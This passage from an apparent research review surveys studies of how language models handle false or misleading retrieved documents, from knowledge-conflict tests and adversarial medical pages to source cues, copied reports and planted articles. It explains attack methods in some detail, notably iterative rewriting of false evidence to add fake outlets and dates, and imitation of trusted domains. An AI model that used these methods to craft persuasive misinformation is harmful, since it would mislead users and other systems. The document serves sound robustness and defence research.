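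Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their basic test, which comes from a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, they told a model, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, larger models tended to keep their trained answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model did so more often than every smaller one). Part of the reason is that small models know fewer of the facts. Most of the smallest could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no correct answer to keep.

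How often a country appears in ordinary text clearly predicted resistance in 17 of the 31 models, but not at all in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. If so, a subject's fame will become a worse guide to how well a model can resist false evidence about it.

How often a fact changes might also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade on facts that change or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than fame did. This would be a problem because changeable facts are the ones on which a model is most likely to reject a true page in favor of outdated memory. Yang and colleagues did not find this pattern in newer models, where the pooled override rate was 53.9% for facts that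 never change and 56.1% for those that change quickly. However, the earlier work measured how far a passage shifted a model's range of possible answers, while Yang and colleagues counted only changes in the final answer.

Models also differ in how strongly they favor supplied text over memory, whatever the fact. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that a single pattern of internal activity controls much of this choice. They identified the pattern using simple factual conflicts. Strengthening it during other tasks, including answering from retrieved documents, helped models from four families make better use of the supplied information. Weakening such a pattern might help a model resist false pages, but it would probably make the model neglect true pages as well, because the pattern is not specific to false information.

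### How coherent the document is

A false claim is more persuasive when the surrounding text supports it. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-sentence false statements with fluent passages of about 90 words that elaborated on the same claims. This made the false answer more likely in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

Coherence may not be the whole explanation, because length alone can have a similar effect. When the researchers put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of false answers from Pythia-2.8B, an older model, rose from 29% to 93%. In newer models, the supporting passages always made the false answer more likely, but unrelated text sometimes made it less likely.

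*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of false document on medical questions. The researchers took 49 questions about whether a treatment works (22 on COVID-19, 27 on other conditions) from the TREC Health Misinformation tracks, a series of tests for search engines. Human assessors had already judged real web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added six kinds of false page written by a language model and gave each of six models one page at a time.

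The table shows how often GPT-5, the newest of the six, gave an answer that agreed with the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded:

| Page supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Harmful page, rewritten in another style | 55.9% | 90.7% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 57.7% | 85.5% |
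| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| New page, based on harmful pages about other questions | 25.3% | 73.6% |
| New page, based on harmful pages about the same question | 6.5% | 59.1% |
| New page, written from scratch to support the wrong answer | 2.6% | 31.1% |

The contrast between the early experiments also appears within this one study, where reversing the facts in an existing page lowered accuracy much less than writing a new page around the false claim. The other five models showed broadly the same pattern. On general health questions, none of them answered correctly more than 5% of the time when given a neutral question and a page written from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues think these pages were so effective because their wording was not tied to any existing text. The pages may also have addressed the question more directly than a typical web page does, and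 the experiment can't separate the effect of that directness from the effect of their coherence.

GPT-5 answered the two sets of questions about equally well without a document, but it resisted false pages far better on COVID-19. A correct answer without a document therefore doesn't show whether the model will change it after reading a false page. The researchers suggest that developers trained models specifically to resist misinformation about the pandemic and gave less attention to less prominent health topics. But the sets also used different kinds of pages, with news articles from early in the pandemic for COVID-19 and general web pages for the rest, and each set contains fewer than 30 questions.

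### How the user asks

The user's wording can strengthen or weaken the influence of a false page. Amirshahi and colleagues asked each question in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumed the right answer, and in a way that assumed the wrong one. A user might write, for example, "My doctor told me that" a useless treatment works, and ask how. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on general health:

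| Page supplied | User assumes the right answer | Neutral | User assumes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Harmful page | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| Helpful page | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |

A user who believes a false claim is therefore more likely to get an answer that repeats it, with or without a search. A helpful page removed most of this effect. The order in the harmful row was common but not universal, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better on rewritten harmful pages when the user assumed the wrong answer.

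Even wording that implies no opinion about the answer can change whether a model follows a document. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The rate at which Qwen3-14B gave its trained answer instead of the document's differed by 95 percentage points between the two. A model's resistance to false documents therefore depends on how the question is worded, and a result from one style of question may not apply to another.

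### Reddit, Wikipedia and the choice of documents

In all these experiments the researchers chose or wrote the false documents, so the results show what can happen when a model is given a false page, not how often ordinary retrieval does harm. Two studies from 2025 tried to measure the effect of more natural documents and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a test built from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had ruled on. Models had to decide whether each claim was true or false, using passages retrieved from a collection of 16,331 taken from Reddit discussions. All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it, even though the prompts warned them that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong. Average accuracy fell from 65.0% without documents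 to 61.6% with one retrieved passage and 60.4% with five.

Accuracy fell much further, to an average of 36.5%, when the models received only passages labelled misleading. Zeng and colleagues applied this label to any passage that had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, whether or not it was false. Because they selected passages that had already misled a language model, accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing is less surprising. Many of the passages contained opinions or true statements about a different period. In one case, a model treated figures from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence against a claim about 2010.

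People may handle such material better. The researchers gave 64 of the claims to four people. The two with only basic political knowledge became more accurate after reading the documents, and the two experts remained highly accurate. Four people are too few to support a general comparison.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, found what they called surprisingly high robustness. They gave 11 models 1,500 general-knowledge questions with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages. One measure was the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with passages was at least as good as the answer without them. The other two tested whether adding passages or changing their order made answers worse. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

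The no-degradation rate can hide a considerable loss of knowledge, because a question that a model gets wrong both times counts as a success. Only a question it could answer without documents can count against it. The share of known answers that it loses is therefore:

share of known answers lost = (1 − no-degradation rate) / accuracy without documents

A model with a no-degradation rate of 90% that could answer half the questions by itself would have lost 20% of its correct answers (0.10 / 0.50). This also explains why larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. They knew more answers at the start, so they had more correct answers that they could lose.

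The results differ mainly because the studies used different documents. Wikipedia is mostly accurate, its passages often contained the answer, and Cao and colleagues deliberately left out planted falsehoods. In RAGuard, 72% of the passages were unrelated to the claim they came with and 11% were misleading, so reading them could do little to help the models. Both studies tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference. The tasks also differed, since assessing a political claim often takes more judgment than answering a general-knowledge question.

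The two studies' results with ordinary retrieval may be consistent. GPT-4o's accuracy on RAGuard fell by 2.5 points with one retrieved passage, and a model can lose that much overall while giving an equally good or better answer in more than 90% of cases. Good results with Wikipedia show that a model can cope with irrelevant passages, but they are little evidence of whether it could reject a false one.

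Accurate documents can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, so a study of false documents needs a comparison with true ones to isolate the effect of misinformation. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, asked GPT-4o 100 questions built around common misconceptions. Without documents, it answered 74 correctly. It lost 37.8% of those correct answers when given three Wikipedia passages and 56.8% when given three false passages instead.

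Some of the Wikipedia passages may not have contained the answer, and Yigit-Sert marked a response wrong whenever it failed to state the correct fact. Yang and colleagues' override rates are less affected by this problem because they count only switches to the planted answer. Six of their models were also right 94.2% of the time when the search results were unaltered.

### What memory cannot check

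A model can't use its memory to recognize a false claim if it never learned the truth, as with events after its training cutoff and many obscure facts. It would also have no relevant memory for a question about an invented world.

Yang and colleagues measured this limit in a test that used summaries instead of search. A model had to summarize three documents it could not read, using reports from an assistant model. The researchers changed one main claim in each report. For example, they changed the report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, so that the design used convolution instead of attention. The models repeated the false claim 24.0% of the time for famous papers published before the models' training cutoffs and 55.4% of the time for papers published after the cutoffs.

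The same thing happened with search. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the lowest override rate of the 14 models, adopted plausible false answers 20.2% of the time on facts that never change and 62.9% of the time on facts that change quickly.

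## Judging a document by its source and its wording

When a page reports something the model never learned, the model can still assess whether the page resembles those that are usually right, much as people believe a newspaper over an anonymous post. Researchers call the signs used in these judgments cues. Source cues show who is responsible for a document and when it appeared. These are the publisher, web domain, author and date. Channel cues show how the text reached the model, for instance through a search tool or in the user's message. Text cues are features of the writing itself, such as exact figures, quotations and a measured tone.

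A cue is useful only if true pages have it more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of true pages on a subject quote a named expert, and 20% of false pages do. Finding such a quotation then multiplies the odds that the page is true by 4 (80/20). If the people who write false pages start inventing experts, and 80% of false pages now quote one, the ratio falls to 1 and the quotation tells the model nothing. The value of a cue therefore depends on how easily a deceiver can imitate it:

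| Cue | What a deceiver needs to do |
|---|---|
| Exact figures, quotations, measured tone | Ask a language model to write them |
| Author's name, date, mention of a respected outlet | Type them into the page |
| Domain that resembles a respected publisher's | Register a web address |
| Arrival through the search tool | Get the page to rank for the model's query |
| Arrival in the user's message | Persuade the user to paste the text |
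| A respected publisher's real domain | Break into the site, or get the publisher to print the claim |

Most signs of a credible source are easy to fake. The real domain is the hardest, because the search engine supplies the address and the page's writer can't change it. But this helps a model only if it relies on that address rather than on the page's own description of its source. The address is also little help on a site such as Reddit, where anyone can post.

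### Preferences for publishers

Models respond to publishers' names. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 mostly small models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets attached, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. A model that ignored the outlet would have chosen each outlet about half the time. The larger models, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4, had strong preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on how they ranked the outlets. Telling them to disregard the source made little difference.

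Preferring a respected outlet was not a mistake, since the two stories differed only in their outlet. Some preferences also suited the subject. In a similar test with research papers, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision.

The models were worse at recognizing a source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that gave its name, but in only 53% of those that gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models generally connected a name with a web address or handle when the two looked alike, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impersonator could exploit this by using a similar-looking address. Credentials also had inconsistent effects. Some models favored outlets with more followers while others favored those with fewer, and the effect of an outlet's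 age could change with whether the prompt gave its age or founding year.

### Ignoring a source the model distrusts

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models refuse to repeat an unreliable story, which a preference between two versions of the same story doesn't show. The test documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling texts with no named source. Each document had a matching source label, and the prompts included an instruction to discard untrustworthy sources.

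In one task, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the unreliable document. These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, where there was one, was in the style of Britannica:

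| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit not knowing | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose between two figures | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Leave the fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

The best result on the first task was Gemini's 37.3% error rate with 4chan documents. The other models in the table repeated unreliable answers at least 95% of the time, whatever the source. They could evidently tell the sources apart, because they usually chose the right figure when a better document was available. But when they had only an unreliable source, as in a data void, they rarely declined to answer because of it.

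Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning helps, and it clearly did when models had to choose between two figures. All the models in the table except GPT-4o reason before answering. But o3 and o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o on the summaries, and barely better when the only answer came from an unreliable source. Larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones in the same family.

Gemini's written reasoning shows one way the errors happened. The reasoning for one summary began with a note that a document was fan fiction and should be used with caution. It later included a draft sentence about grants that only the fan fiction mentioned, and the finished summary named the invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

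Writing style, like the source label, probably influenced the models. Ahdritz and Kleiman also took 413 pairs of real articles, each with one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail such as the color of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version in 28.8% of cases. With the invented documents, it failed in only 11% to 17% of cases when the unreliable text had no named source. The unreliable articles in the real pairs had no named source either, but they read like ordinary news. The subjects and details also differed between the two tests, so style may not account for the whole increase.

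Gemini failed on 24.0% of the real pairs, nearly always because it abstained. When prompted for an explanation, it typically rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy but cited the conflict between the documents as its reason for not answering. This is another case where a model detected the less trustworthy document but didn't act on that correctly. All of these models have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better.

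### The sources assistants choose for themselves

In ordinary use the assistant searches for itself, so its exposure to bad sources depends partly on what it finds and selects. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, gave three models questions that people had really asked chatbots and made them search the web. They then looked up the retrieved sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates publishers' credibility. The shares below are for the sites it had rated:

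| Model | Highly credible, factual questions | Highly credible, questions needing judgment | Low credibility, both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 75.8% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 71.7% | 2.5–4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.2% | 70.1% | 2.1–4.1% |

The remaining sites had medium credibility. These figures cover only about 8,000 of some 55,600 retrieved links, or 14%. Ceron and colleagues left out blogs, social media, shops and campaign groups, and Media Bias/Fact Check rates mainly Western publishers. A new site that imitates a newspaper would probably have no rating. An average over many subjects can also hide problems with particular ones. For example, chatbots have cited state media when asked about the subjects of propaganda campaigns.

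Models with more credible sources did not give more accurate answers in a study by Ceron and colleagues, which used an automatic fact-checker to score answers to factual questions from 0 to 1. Gemini had the smallest share of highly credible sites, but its score rose from 0.867 without search to 0.916 with it, the highest of the three models. GPT-5.4 had the largest share, but its score barely changed (0.890 to 0.896), and Claude's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model that knows less may have more to gain from searching.

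*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assessed individual pages instead of publishers. It collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems had returned for 100 questions, and a language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, neutrality, a named author and the reputation of the domain. GPT-5's sources scored highest overall, at 89.1 out of 100, and the other systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4. Google's first five ordinary search results scored 79.9, slightly higher than the sources chosen by three Gemini models and Perplexity, so an assistant's choice of sources is not always better than the search ranking. One of the paper's authors works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

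A well-made false page could score well on this test. Under the scoring guide, a page gets full marks for accuracy when its claims are verifiable and cite primary sources, and middling marks when they are plausible but unsupported. The scoring model judged this from the page's text, so it could mistake invented references for real ones. Jin and colleagues compared its scores with those of two graduate students on 45 pages, and the accuracy scores differed by 0.37 points on average. This agreement doesn't help if a false page would deceive human readers too.

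### Whether a search result carries extra authority

Models might also trust a claim more because of how they receive it. Suppose an assistant guesses that a customer has a certain contract and saves the guess in its notes. When it retrieves the note days later, the note has a record number and a timestamp, so the guess looks like something the assistant has looked up, even though nobody has checked it.

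Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested a simplified version of this problem on Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to choose which of three color codes was assigned to an item, or abstain. In the first study, Claude gave a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when an earlier tool result had stated it, and in 0 of 22 when an earlier assistant message had stated it. A repeat four days later produced 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. Although the rate for tool results had halved, the gap was still too large to be plausibly due to chance.

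The apparent advantage of tool results largely disappeared in a third study. Bronder told the model in advance that it would receive two records, one from a tool and one as plain text, and put both in the final message. Only one of them gave a code for the item in question. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did. In the first two studies, the model was told to retrieve a record, and only the tool result fulfilled that instruction, which may explain the earlier gap.

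The first study also tested a tool result with added notices, one of which marked the record as "unchecked". Claude adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials with the notices, no fewer than without them. In another 12 trials per condition, the stated code was correct, and Claude gave it in 3 trials with the notices and 11 without. Nothing in the conversation distinguished correct codes from wrong ones, so it makes more sense to combine the two sets of trials. Overall, Claude accepted 18 of 36 records with the notices and 25 of 36 without, a difference that could be chance.

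For the same reason, adopting a wrong code was not clearly a failure of judgment. The model had no evidence against the record, and the task encouraged using what it was given. In a separate run, Claude could check each code with a reliable tool. It checked and answered correctly in all 144 conversations, but that run also changed the instructions, and checking had no downside.

Other experiments don't support a fixed ranking of channels either. The models tested by Yang and colleagues accepted wrong calculations far more often from a tool than from the user, but accepted false search results about equally often from either source. In the advertising study by Davidson and colleagues, the false text had a much larger effect when it came from the user. The channel can't help a model choose among search results, since true and false pages arrive through the same tool.

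### How better writing makes a false claim more believable

The most detailed test of text cues is MISBELIEF, which Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Facade of Truth*. They started with 1,600 real news articles, 200 in each of eight fields such as health, sport and politics. GPT-4.1 wrote three false claims from each article, 4,800 in total. The easy claims contained obvious errors, the medium ones mixed true and false details, and the hard ones stayed close to the article but distorted its meaning.

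GPT-4.1 then produced three pieces of false evidence for each claim. In three separate roles, it drafted social media comments that hinted the claim was true, criticized each comment's authenticity, and rewrote the comment to answer the criticism. It repeated the last two steps for up to five rounds. For the claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America, the first draft was a comment from someone surprised to hear that eclipses affect phones. By the third round, it had become a report that Televisión Nacional de Chile had interviewed local astronomers about brief disruptions to satellite communications.

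Models then rated each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). Wan and colleagues count seven models, although two of these are Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning. These are GPT-5's average ratings:

| Evidence shown | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| First drafts | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| After one round of rewriting | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
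| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The evidence raised belief in false claims by an average of 93.0% across all the models. That percentage is hard to interpret because the rating scale starts at 1. GPT-5's rating of hard claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, an increase of 102%, but the same change on a scale from 0 to 4 would be an increase of 210%. A clearer description is that the rating rose by about half the length of the scale, from well below the midpoint to well above it. If a rating of 3 or less counts as rejecting the claim, GPT-5 rejected 95.3% of hard claims without the evidence and 25.6% with it.

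The first drafts had little effect, and on hard claims they made GPT-5 slightly more skeptical. The claims were equally false throughout, so the later rise in its ratings came from how the evidence was written. Some of the rewriting added source cues, which are easy to add. The share of pieces mentioning one of five well-known news organizations rose from 0.8% in the first drafts to 26.5% after three rounds, and the share containing a date or other time reference rose from 3.8% to 43.8%. The method also worked on 250 false claims from existing collections of misinformation, where GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.65 to 3.02 after three rounds.

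### How much doubt was warranted

A higher rating was not necessarily a mistake. The prompt asked the model whether it believed the claim "based on the provided evidence", all of which favored the claim, and the model could not search for opposing sources. Two misinformation experts, also working without a search engine, found most of the evidence believable. They gave 200 pieces an average credibility of 3.79 out of 5 and rated 89.5% of them at 3 or higher.

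We can roughly estimate how far the ratings should have moved by treating positions on the scale as probabilities. GPT-5's belief in the hard claims then rose from about 24% to 73%, which multiplies the odds by almost 9. Three independent reports would justify this if each were only about twice as likely to appear when the claim was true as when it was false. That is not too much trust to place in a news report. However, the ratings are not really probabilities, and the three reports all came from one model, so they deserved less weight than independent ones.

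The experiment also lacks a comparison with true claims. If GPT-5 rated true claims with genuine evidence at 4.8, its 3.91 for false claims would show considerable caution. A rating of 3.9 for true claims would mean that it couldn't distinguish them from false ones. MISBELIEF therefore shows that good writing can change a model's judgment substantially, but not how often a model with normal web access would accept the false claim.

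Wan and colleagues also tested whether the evidence changed the advice that models gave, using 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated. GPT-5's advice changed in 29% of cases. They built these questions only from claims that GPT-5 had first rejected and then accepted after seeing the evidence, so the figure would presumably be lower across all claims.

Reasoning made matters worse in this test. With the third-round evidence, Qwen-turbo rated hard claims at 4.05 when it reasoned and 3.36 when it didn't. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the evidence is coherent than to whether it is true. Reasoning models were better at choosing between two figures in the SMeL Test, and Yang and colleagues found that reasoning versions of Qwen gave up fewer correct answers, but those models had a more reliable document or a correct memory to set against the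 false evidence. In MISBELIEF, a model that reasoned carefully from the material in front of it would often reach the false conclusion.

### Warning the model about deceptive intent

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model, the analyst, reads the claim and the evidence and writes a warning about how the evidence might influence readers. The first model then sees the warning before the evidence. These were GPT-5's ratings of hard claims with the third-round evidence:

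| Analyst | Average rating | Claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3.37 | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 64.4% |

GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may be why its warnings worked best. Real deceivers would not usually use the same model as the analyst. Even with GPT-4.1's warnings, GPT-5 was still more inclined to believe the hard claims than when it had no evidence.

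The analyst was probably not detecting deception. It was instructed to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, and accurate evidence for a true claim does that too. To show that intent was recognizable, Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 classified about 99% of the false evidence as supporting its claim, but a genuine news report would pass the same test. Some warnings also included a judgment of the claim itself. One, about a supposed discovery that a portrait showed Bonnie Prince Charlie as a woman, added that no credible scholarship supported the claim. The first model could have lowered its rating because of that judgment alone.

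Wan and colleagues do not report testing the warnings on true claims, so the false rejection rate is unknown. If the warnings lower belief in true claims as much as in false ones, they make the model more skeptical but no better at telling true from false.

### When someone alters a reliable article

A deceiver can also start with an accurate article and change only the facts that matter. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested this with 190 claims in each of four languages. Fact-checkers had found most of the claims false. A separate model removed any sentence that gave away the verdict from the fact-checkers' articles, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, judged each claim using its article. Shah then damaged the articles by deleting random sentences, deleting the most relevant ones, replacing sentences with unrelated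 text, or altering details in the most relevant sentences.

Altering details lowered accuracy the most. With the intact English articles, Llama correctly judged 80.0% of the false claims to be refuted. This fell to 55.8% when Shah deleted 40% of the targeted sentences, and to 22.1% when Shah altered details in 40% of them instead. Altering details in 70% lowered it to 16.8%. In German, Llama's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 30.5% with details altered in 40% of the targeted sentences, and to 24.2% with 70%.

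In the other two languages, Greek and Romanian, Llama identified only 24.7% and 17.9% of false claims even when the articles were intact. Translating the claims into English raised these figures to 64.2% and 50.5%. Assistants may therefore be worse at using accurate evidence in less common languages. Both models are small and date from 2024, so current assistants probably do better in all four languages.

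Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct verdict, but an altered article might no longer refute the claim, so a model that read it faithfully would be marked wrong. The reasoning scores are consistent with this. Another model, DeepSeek R1, scored how well Llama used the evidence it received. In English, under the heaviest alteration, Llama's average reasoning score fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, while its accuracy fell by almost four-fifths. Llama often reasoned fairly well from false information. A careful reader might notice the gap left by a deleted passage, but an altered figure in an otherwise professional article may leave no sign in the text. A model that doesn't already know the fact would need the original article or another report to discover the change.

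## Checking documents against one another

A model that can't detect an altered figure from memory or from the page itself can still look for corroboration, which is support for a claim from sources that did not get it from one another. Corroboration can expose a well-written false page on a subject the model's training did not cover, if someone else has published the truth and the model can tell separate reports from copies.

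### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose a model gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds three pages that make the claim. Each page is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. If the three writers worked separately, each page multiplies the odds by 3:

odds after reading = (1 / 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3 to 1

The claim is now 75% likely. But if two of the pages copied the third, they would contain the claim whether or not the third was right, so they add nothing:

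odds after reading = (1 / 9) × 3 = 1 to 3

That is a probability of only 25%. A model that mistook the copies for separate reports would accept a claim that is probably false.

Many real sources fall somewhere between these cases. Two reporters might interview different people but rely on the same press release. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth if each report is right 65% of the time. The last column below applies their results to a claim that starts at 50%:

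| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Probability of the claim after all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation between sources' errors removes much of the benefit of extra reports. Under a standard formula for normally distributed errors, k sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten sources are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of sources can be worth more than 3.3.

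Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and their method misses reworded copies. They also classified 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI model. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 31 they shared syndicated material, a press release or a republished article. The other 27 were false matches, mostly login pages and other standard text. A search that returns articles from five newspapers may therefore have found only one piece of reporting.

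A model's memory isn't fully independent of the web either, since the model learned from web pages. If a popular misconception appears in both its training data and a retrieved page, their agreement is weak evidence that the claim is true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible.

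### Whether models notice copies

To test how models count repeated reports, Metales and colleagues invented people and outlets, so that no model could check a claim from memory. Each model read one or more short reports and answered whether the claim was true. These are the shares of 80 false claims that the models accepted:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
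|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

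The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, even when a note stated that the copies came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after a single report, so repetition could have little further effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most responsive to the notes, but it overcorrected. Three copies of one report provide no more evidence than the report itself, so a consistent model would have accepted about 64% of the claims with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none and called 90% of them false. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more sensible.

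The models in the experiment had no way to tell true claims from false ones, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The acceptance rates therefore measure how models count evidence, but don't show how often repetition misleads a model that can search for more evidence.

Outside experiments, copied reports aren't labeled as copies, and a rewrite of one story can look just like a separate account of the same event. A model may therefore need information about each report's sources. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compared two ways of combining reports that a small language model had read. With the method that ignored the reports' origins, confidence rose as reports based on the same evidence accumulated, without a comparable gain in accuracy. The method that took origins into account remained well calibrated, meaning its confidence stayed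 close to its accuracy.

A developer can also remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of suspected copies. The model then accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from between 57% and 67%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Copies rewritten with invented details were harder to catch, and phi4 still accepted 34% of those.

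Telling a model to count each source once can make its probability estimates worse. Shao and colleagues gave four models this instruction and compared their estimates with the mathematically correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol followed it almost perfectly, so when reports shared a source label but had independent errors, they discarded useful evidence and their estimates got worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in that case, but it did better when the reports were exact copies. An assistant that treats two articles in the same newspaper as one source could make the same mistake if different reporters investigated separately.

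### One false article in an invented world

Counting sources correctly helps only if the model looks for more than one. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this by building four small imitation internets, each with about 20 websites, and filling them with thousands of articles about invented events. They designed 43% of the sites to have low credibility. They removed any question that a strong model could answer without searching, and let the tested models search and open articles without limit.

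In the second condition, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the results for the model's first search. It contradicted the true answer with made-up details such as statistics or the names of studies. The true articles remained available. Each model answered 587 questions ten times in each condition:

| Model | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article added | Searches and page openings, ordinary | Searches and page openings, false article added |
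|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two other models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never searched and scored close to zero in both conditions. GPT-5 lost at least 72% of the answers it would otherwise have got right. On a small random sample of questions from one of the worlds, people scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. This shows the task was possible, but the sample is too small for a precise comparison.

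The models searched barely more when the results included the false article. GPT-5 averaged only 0.16 more searches and page openings per question. Its ordinary searches may have turned up a true article that contradicted the false one, so we can't tell from the average whether it missed the conflict or found it and believed the false article. Individual cases suggest that both happened. Many failures came after only one or two searches or page openings, but GPT-5 made 162 while trying to work out one timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

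GPT-5's stated confidence also gave little warning that its answers had become less accurate. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 30 to 64 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 95% to 82%, while its accuracy fell by 47 points.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that the models trusted the false article because it came first, but they didn't test this by putting the article lower in the results. The article was also written to give a specific answer to the question, whereas the true answer to a comparison or a timeline might require several articles. In the medical study by Amirshahi and colleagues, pages that directly supported a false answer were also the most damaging, and position couldn't have affected that result because each model saw only one page.

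### Planted pages that recommend a product

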